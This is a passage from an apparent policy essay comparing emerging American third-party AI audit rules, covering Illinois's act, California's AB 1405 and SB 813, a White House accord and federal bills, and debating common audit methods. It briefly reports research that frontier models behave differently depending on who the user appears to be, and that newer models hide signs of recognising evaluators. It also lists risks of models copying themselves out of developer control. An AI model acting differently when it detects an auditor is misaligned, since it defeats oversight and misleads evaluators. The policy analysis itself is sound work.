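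Some of these duties are easy to audit. An auditor can compare the date of a report with the date of a release, or search internal records for incidents that the developer never reported. The framework is harder to audit because the developer writes it, and a lax framework is easier to meet.

The audit report has four elements, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists:

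- an evaluation of whether the developer has substantially complied with the act
- an assessment of its internal controls and governance
- any material deviations from the requirements
- recommendations for improvement, where appropriate

An auditor's conclusion can depend on how they interpret the words "substantially" and "material". Suppose a developer's framework promises four safety tests before every release. The developer releases three models in a year and runs 11 of the 12 tests, but skips the hacking test on its most capable model. One auditor might report substantial compliance because the developer ran 92% of the tests, while another might call the missing test a material deviation because hacking was the greatest risk. The act's wording allows both judgements, so an auditor should define materiality before starting work.

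#### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

According to Skadden, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are the profession's rules for auditing financial statements. They require auditors to be trained and independent, to exercise due care, and to gather enough evidence to give reasonable assurance. Accountants normally use a separate set of rules, called attestation standards, when they report on other matters, such as compliance with a law.

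If the phrase has its accounting meaning in Illinois, an auditor would have to plan the work, supervise assistants, keep records of the evidence and reach a high level of confidence. But rules for auditing accounts do not cover how many times an auditor should try to make a model help with a weapon, or what to do if the model detects that it is being tested.

The phrase could also mean whatever standards AI auditors generally accept. This reading fits the subject better but gives auditors less to follow, since only 7% of auditors surveyed in 2022 used a standardised framework. An auditor who invented a method could argue that no accepted standard ruled it out.

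Illinois's emergency management and homeland security office may clarify this before 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which calls the office the "Agency", gives it the job of issuing guidance and requires it to consult the attorney general. Guidance that named a standard and a level of assurance would remove much of the doubt.

The act also requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer hires the auditor, so it will be the first to judge whether a firm has that competence. A register of qualified firms or a state-recognised accreditation would give the developer less discretion.

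#### Redaction and penalties

According to Cooley, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the full text to the agency and the attorney general by the same deadline. Readers can check the summary against the redacted version, which HireVue's audience could not easily do. But if the developer redacts the auditor's methods and results, the public version may contain little more than the conclusion.

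California's 2025 law requires frontier developers to publish certain documents, which they may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. If Illinois developers did the same with audit reports, readers could at least see which parts of the audit were missing.

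In Illinois, officials will be able to compare the public and complete versions of a report. Journalists may not be able to, because the act exempts specified information from the state's freedom of information law. To check whether even a complete report was accurate, an inspector would also need the auditor's working papers, such as test logs and interview notes.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The largest developers earn far more, so the published report may put more pressure on them than the fine.

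### California: a register and designated verifiers

California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026. AB 1405 controls who may sell certain audits, and SB 813 creates a category of expert bodies that the state will designate. The duties in both laws fall on auditors, verifiers and a state agency. Neither requires an annual audit like the one in Illinois.

#### AB 1405

California's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, as CalMatters explains. Auditors must pay an annual fee, provide required information and display the number they receive in their advertising. After each audit, they must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. An earlier version of the bill would have started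 the scheme in 2027.

Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Audit firms may not prevent employees from reporting certain wrongdoing or retaliate against those who do. This protection matters because employees may be the only people who both know that an audit was poor and have a reason to report it. A client that received a lenient audit is unlikely to complain, and a job applicant who read the report couldn't tell that the auditor had skipped tests.

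The agency may also receive few complaints, as New York's consumer protection department did. A careless auditor could stay on the register for years unless the agency looks for bad audits itself. The registration number could help that auditor, because clients may mistake it for the state's approval.

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Such standards exist for ISO/IEC 42001 certification audits, but someone who tests an AI system for bias or dangerous abilities may reasonably conclude that none exists for that work and choose their own method. The clause avoids forcing auditors to use an unsuitable standard, and it will become stricter without any change in the law if good standards appear. Until then, the audits that are hardest to do are subject to the fewest rules. The agency could use its power to adopt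 regulations under the law to identify the standards it considers appropriate.

Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from the law's independence rules and from some of the duties to report information to the agency. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

This spares accountants from answering to two sets of rules, and the board can already revoke a licence. But accountants train in accounting, tax and auditing, not in testing language models, and the board may have little experience of judging such work. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. A register could therefore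 list what each auditor is competent to audit, so that a firm might qualify to examine a company's controls but not its models.

#### SB 813

SB 813 began as a more ambitious bill. The table follows its main versions, as summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | Who would choose the verifiers | Where the standards would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The attorney general, for renewable three-year terms | Each verifier's own plan, subject to minimum requirements from the attorney general |
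| First version with a commission | A new California AI Standards and Safety Commission | Each verifier's own plan, submitted to the commission |
| Second version with a commission | The commission, or another one proposed in a separate bill, would set the criteria for qualifying | The commission would develop standards for assessing AI systems |
| Enacted law | The Government Operations Agency | Working groups would help the agency identify standards |

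In the original version, private bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. Applicants would have had to plan for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful persuasion and models that copy themselves out of a developer's control. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed this protection when they brought in the commission.

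The second version with a commission most closely resembled the American accounting board. The commission would have written standards for AI auditors, set procedures for suspending them and decided what a verifier needed to qualify. It would have had to exist by 1 July 2027.

The enacted law, which has no commission, requires the Government Operations Agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations". These are bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must also convene working groups to hear from interested parties about which standards to use and the agency's procedures and criteria, and then report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each verifier must send annual reports to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

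The change from a commission that develops standards to an agency that identifies them matters because the agency cannot write a standard where none exists, although its working groups may persuade someone else to do so. The law also expects verifiers to know which metrics and methods to use, so two verifiers could assess the same model in different ways.

The law creates a public agency that must consider what makes a good verifier, which no American state had done before for AI. The agency could use its procedures to require verifiers to keep their working papers and let it inspect them. If it doesn't, the annual reports will mostly contain verifiers' own accounts of their work.

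### The White House accord

Six companies promised to hire outside auditors without waiting for a law. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX joined President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The title uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

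1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and auditors and receives their reports.

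The design resembles how large companies already oversee their accounts. It lets an auditor report bad news to someone other than the managers responsible for it, which would help if a developer tried to soften a finding. But the third layer calls for an "auditor or evaluator", so it could be met by an evaluator who measures one dangerous ability or by an auditor who examines the whole system of controls. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies to do the assessments, and wants minimum qualifications and an independent review of assessors' work.

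The original accord had no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

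These deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards that its controls must meet. This is awkward because, under ISAE 3000, an auditor should establish that suitable criteria exist before accepting an assurance engagement. The auditor could use the month to press for definite standards, but helping to write them would mean later reviewing its own work. Alternatively, the company and auditor could first sign a contract only for planning, and agree on the audit itself once the standards are ready.

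No deadline applies to finishing an audit, so for now a company could keep its promise by hiring a firm in December and receiving its first report whenever the two agreed. The pledges are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, and the document says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace this arrangement, and perhaps the state laws too. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of a broad AI bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). One section covers audits and assessments by independent verification organisations, a term California also uses, which would be private bodies with a federal licence. Another covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing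 body.

Licensing audit firms would be stricter than registering them if the government tested their competence before granting a licence and could withdraw the licence after a bad audit. Licensing would be little more than registration if applicants only had to submit a plan.

Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill draws on the June draft and proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Its requirements vary with developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments instead of rules that vary by state.

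The bill is one of dozens on AI in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Auditors preparing for 2028 should therefore plan for the Illinois law, though a federal law could change their duties.

### Which questions are settled

The new American rules settle who must have an audit better than they settle what a good audit is.

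| Question | Illinois act | California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The acts regulate auditors and verifiers instead | Six companies, by their own promise |
| Who may do the work? | An independent party with demonstrated expertise | Registered auditors from 2029; the state will also designate verifiers | An independent auditor or evaluator |
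| What are the criteria? | The act's duties, including the developer's own framework | The relevant state law, with recognised standards where appropriate ones exist | Whether the company's controls work |
| Who receives the report? | The state; the public gets a summary and a redacted version | The client, for an audit under AB 1405 | The board committee |
| What happens if the audit is poor? | Officials can read the complete report, but would need the working papers to check it | The agency can investigate and remove a registered auditor | The company decides whether to hire someone else |

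The first compulsory Illinois audits may begin on the day California's agency is due to have its rules for verifiers in place, a year before California's register has to open. Illinois developers will therefore have to choose auditors before either state has a list of tested firms.

At least until regulators issue guidance, auditors and their clients make most of the technical choices, such as how many times to repeat a test and whether a 4% failure rate is a pass. Registers and expertise requirements don't settle these questions. Even "generally accepted auditing standards" would settle the level of assurance only if the phrase has its accounting meaning. The market may produce common answers, as clients and insurers once helped to do in accounting, but developers will be the main customers and have reasons to prefer cheap, lenient answers.

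Inspection has the best evidence of the four controls but the smallest role in these rules. California's agency can investigate a complaint, and officials in Illinois can read a report, but neither arrangement is equivalent to a board that regularly reopens audits whether or not anyone has complained. Such a board could start with the largest frontier developers. If ten of them each had one audit a year, and a team of four inspectors needed three weeks for each audit, the team could inspect all ten in 30 weeks. In the first year, it would learn how much auditors' methods differ for the same job.

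## The case for and against fixing common methods now

An inspection board could find out how much auditors' methods differ, but it could rarely fault an auditor's choice of method until someone decides which methods are acceptable. Legislators could press for common methods now, in time for the first compulsory audits in Illinois, or wait until auditors have more experience.

### What common methods would achieve

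The argument for acting early has four premises.

1. Readers need to compare audit results, and they can't if every auditor measures differently.
2. Without a common method, clients and regulators can't tell good auditors from poor ones.
3. Companies that choose their own auditors will look for the easiest audit.
4. A method fixed today would solve these problems without creating worse ones.

Some readers need to compare audits more than others. A regulator deciding which of 50 vendors to investigate needs comparable results, while a nurse who has applied to one hospital mainly wants to know whether that hospital's tool met a sensible limit. New York's auditors shared a formula but still chose different comparator groups, so a common method is worth having only if it also settles such details.

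The second premise is overstated. A regulator can test audit firms on a tool with a known fault, whatever methods they use. But that test can't settle a disagreement between competent auditors about a real tool, such as the dispute about which nursing applicants to count.

The case for common methods is strongest where companies shop for audits. Suppose five honest firms use five defensible methods, and a vendor's tool has a 30% chance of passing under each. If the vendor can learn all five results before choosing a firm, its chance of finding at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the vendor still gains from shopping even when every auditor is honest. A common method would remove most of that gain, but it would not stop dishonest auditors. Many auditors in Gujarat were dishonest even though they had clear legal limits to measure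 against.

### The argument for waiting

Opponents of early standards mostly dispute the fourth premise. At a California Senate hearing in July 2025, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors, "premature". Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, reports that she warned a registry without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and "breed distrust". In a joint letter quoted in a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, the Chamber and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources.

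The coalition's complaint about standards was fair, but it was an odd reason to oppose AB 1405. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the coalition objected to a "mandatory third-party AI auditing regime", but the bill regulated auditors and did not require any company to have an audit. It also contained rules of professional conduct, one of the things the coalition said the field lacked.

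A year later, the Chamber opposed SB 813 unless it was amended. At that point, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write the missing standards. The Chamber argued that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. This is consistent with the Chamber's earlier position if international bodies should write the standards, as the trade group TechNet has recommended. But together, the two positions would leave auditors without standards for years. Meanwhile, legislators had removed audit requirements from bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots.

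Technical doubts are a better reason for caution. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, as Krywko describes. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the apparent user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer apparent AI company employees more cautiously and with longer reasoning. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce says such recognition is no longer visible in newer models' reasoning.

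That finding shows how a fixed method can go wrong. If a standard had required auditors to search a model's reasoning for signs that it had recognised them, an auditor who followed it exactly with a newer model would find nothing, and might conclude that the model treated everyone alike.

Standards can also be slow to change. Japan's economy ministry issued standards for system audits in 1985 and revised them in 1996, 2004, 2018 and 2023, according to *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023). The shortest gap between versions was five years, and the vendor in the hiring case would have updated its tool more than a dozen times in that period.

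An early standard might also protect established companies. A $300,000 audit would cost 6% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $5 million a year, but 0.06% for one that earns $500 million. Illinois avoids most of this problem by exempting smaller developers. Companies' influence over the standard's content is harder to deal with. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that companies may shape standards to suit themselves, and large companies can best afford to send staff to years of meetings.

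Each of these arguments applies more strongly to some parts of an audit than to others. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's law for frontier developers, calls for auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, repeat its tests of what the model can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate. Auditors already know how to compare a written promise with company records, and they can rerun a developer's tests if they have the same model and instructions. But nobody has a settled method for deciding how many failed attacks show that a safeguard works, or how cautious a framework should be. Immature science is therefore a reason to delay fixing some methods, but not to delay rules on keeping records or counting job applicants.

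### When a poor audit is worse than none

A bad standard could do more harm than no standard if it produced audits that reassure people without good reason, a problem critics call "audit-washing". In a 2022 report for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu argued that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst diverts attention from harm or excuses it (summarised in Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*). They found that even some outside checks gave false assurance, because the auditors had judged companies against the companies' own goals.

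A poor audit becomes dangerous when readers trust it more than the evidence warrants and then act differently, especially by dropping other checks. If nobody believes it, the main loss is the money spent on it.

Suppose 20 of 100 hiring tools discriminate. Employers test the tools themselves and reject ten of the 20, so ten remain in use. A new law then requires an outside audit, which catches only 30% of discriminatory tools. If employers keep testing and the audit catches 30% of the discriminatory tools they miss, seven remain in use, three fewer than before the law. If employers stop testing because the law now requires an audit, 14 remain in use, four more than before.

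By this test, New York's hiring audits have probably been more wasteful than harmful. The audits have many faults, but few applicants seem to find the results, and employers who commission them are still subject to discrimination law. The audits could still do harm if legislators concluded that the problem had been dealt with.

A poor audit is most dangerous when it limits liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 813, the March 2025 version of the bill would have given defendants a complete defence if their AI product was certified when it injured someone, unless they had acted intentionally. The committee imagined a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the software's developer for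 negligence.

The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, counted itself among the few bodies likely to qualify. Legislators later weakened the bill's defence and then dropped it. An amendment proposed in July 2026 was more sensible. It would have made an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A company could then have cited a good audit, and an injured person could have shown that a bad one had missed the problem.

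Supporters of early mandates reply that auditors will not develop better methods unless they have audits to do. A 2024 US government report, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405, noted that audits were already starting while technical standards were still in development. It called for auditors to show their work so that others could evaluate it. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, also expects evaluation practice to advance alongside longer-term standards.

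New York's experience partly supports this reply. Researchers found the inconsistent comparator groups because the law had forced companies to publish more than 100 audits. But three years after the rules took effect, the city had not changed the formulas. Mandatory audits improve methods only if outsiders can see the results and someone is responsible for revising the rules.

### What the parties want

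Anthropic's position has changed in two years. In March 2024 the company expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but thought it unclear which standards would work. It wrote that "the way to learn that is to prototype such a regime". In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

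Anthropic's proposal would require developers to start working with an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review. Meanwhile, the government would develop standards for evaluators and consider licensing them. Anthropic therefore wants evaluation to be required before the methods for it are finished. As a large developer, it can afford the evaluations more easily than a small competitor can.

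OpenAI supported both California laws and wants Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. In 2025 it had recommended that private companies do impact assessments instead, which give outsiders no independent conclusion.

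*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed audit system could ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), its co-author Miranda Bogen says a good system needs clear goals, a suitable mix of methods, specific metrics and money for independent oversight. She argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but misses real risks. These conditions favour precise criteria, but they also count against adopting a single common test, because no one method covers everything.

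Some civil society groups want the people a system affects to help decide what auditors look for. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed citizen panels or juries to advise on audits of algorithms with large social effects. Hartmann and colleagues include affected communities among the third parties who can carry out audits. In the hiring case, a panel of rejected applicants might ask why so many women abandoned the questionnaire, a pattern a statistician could treat as missing data. The panel would be less useful for choosing a sample size, so it should help choose which harms to audit for and what limits are acceptable, and leave the calculations to specialists.

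Audit firms have money at stake. The European think tank interface cites an estimate that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030, and it wants governments to support the market with grants and competitions. Eticas, which sells audits, supported SB 813. Most audit firms would benefit from compulsory audits, but not from a common method. A firm that has spent years building its own test could lose its advantage if all firms had to use a common one, while a firm whose test became the standard would gain a great deal. Standards bodies should therefore consult audit firms but not let them control the vote.

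### Duties first, measures later

One compromise is to fix auditors' duties now and leave the measures to a body that can revise them. Auditors would have to record their plan before testing, keep their working papers, explain their methods and report any evidence a company withheld. These duties do not depend on how models work, so they would not become outdated when a vendor replaced its model. Goodman and Tréhu similarly want auditors at least to state clearly which standard they have applied when there is no consensus on one.

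The version of AB 1405 that the Senate considered in July 2025 would have required auditors to file a standard operating procedure detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether they followed good practice. The state would have published these procedures. A regulator could then compare 30 of them, turn the points where auditors already agreed into rules, and concentrate its research on the points where they differed.

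If rules cover only auditors' conduct, an auditor can still openly use a weak test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules. The blueprint reads as a list of obligations, but some of them, including third-party audits and comparable transparency reports, depend on prerequisites it does not state. A law that requires audits in 2028 should therefore also specify who will supply the measures for those audits, and by when.

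Several researchers would give that job to a permanent board. David Manheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that writing standards without such a board can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and companies ignore them. Their board would develop audit methods and update them as AI changes. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) adapts the idea to the EU, proposing that a vetted group of independent researchers, housed in institutions created by the AI Act, maintain standards for evaluating general-purpose models. The group would try to ensure that others can reproduce a test and that its results hold outside the test.

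Raji and colleagues propose a board with wider powers, which would decide what an audit should cover, monitor auditors and discipline those who break the rules. Brundage and colleagues also take the US accounting board as a model for overseeing audit quality. Giving one board all these jobs helps because inspectors who reopen audits are the first to see where a standard is unclear. But the board may be slow to admit that auditors went wrong by following its own standard.

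The Chamber's objection to seven generalists applies to all these boards. A board could answer it by having panels of specialists draft each standard and making only the final decision itself. Funding is a harder problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises concerns about proposals modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, because they assume that the industry will pay. A compulsory fee, like the one that funds the accounting board, would at least stop a developer from withdrawing its money after an unfavourable audit. The Council treats such open questions as design requirements rather than reasons for delay, which seems right if the law settles them before the first audit.

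The board could also put an expiry date on every measure. If the board did not renew or replace a measure within, say, two years, it would lapse and auditors would have to justify their own choice. When the board replaced a measure, auditors could report results on both the old and new measures for a year, so that readers could see whether the tool or only the test had changed.

### One standard or many

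The Chamber's point about expertise also supports separate standards for each sector. A hiring standard has to define an applicant, while a standard for cancer screening has to set an acceptable miss rate. A single standard for both would again require only "appropriate accuracy". But an auditor in any sector should keep working papers and disclose conflicts of interest, so one general standard can cover these duties of conduct.

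General-purpose models are hard to place in this scheme because the same model may screen job applicants at one company and summarise medical records at another. One practical solution is to write a separate standard for the model's dangerous abilities and have each sector's standard cover the products built on the model. The auditor of a hiring tool would then test the complete tool for differences in results between men and women, rather than rely on the model developer's audit.

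The case for separate state standards is weaker. TechNet points out that Ohio and Connecticut are considering or trying their own approaches, and that their definitions of good practice could conflict. A vendor might sell the same tool in all three states, so differences between state methods would add to its costs without giving applicants any new information. States could adopt the same measures and still set different limits.

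### Pilots with several auditors

A pilot in which several firms audit the same system could help determine which methods are ready to become common. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have let California's commission run voluntary pilots to test its standards. Researchers have also begun testing methods on a small scale. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a prototype with a table of responsibilities, interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template. The researchers tried it on real systems and discussed it with experts. Such a trial can show that a method is usable, but not whether a second team would reach the same conclusion.

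A better pilot would have two rounds. The organisers would freeze one version of the hiring tool, plant a gap of 11 percentage points between men and women, and give five firms the same records. Each firm would use its own method in the first round and a proposed common method in the second.

| Round | Gaps the five firms report, in percentage points | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| Own methods | 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 | 11 |
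| Proposed common method | 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 | 11 |

The common method brings the firms' results into agreement, but those results are all wrong, perhaps because the method leaves out people who abandoned the questionnaire. Without a planted gap, the pilot would have made the method look successful. The organisers should find out what the firm that reported 12 did differently before they fix a common method.

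Five audits of a hiring tool at $30,000 each would cost $150,000, which is cheap for a rule that might apply to hundreds of employers. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, five audits of a frontier developer would cost $1.5 million to $3 million even at the lowest level of assurance. The developer would also have to share confidential information with five firms. It would be more realistic to have a second auditor repeat only part of the first one's work.

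Illinois could pay for a second auditor in 2028 at two or three developers that agreed to take part, without delaying its audits. The state could ask both auditors which requirements the developer had met and which deviations were material. Where they disagreed despite having the same evidence, the state would know which words in the law it had to define first in its guidance.
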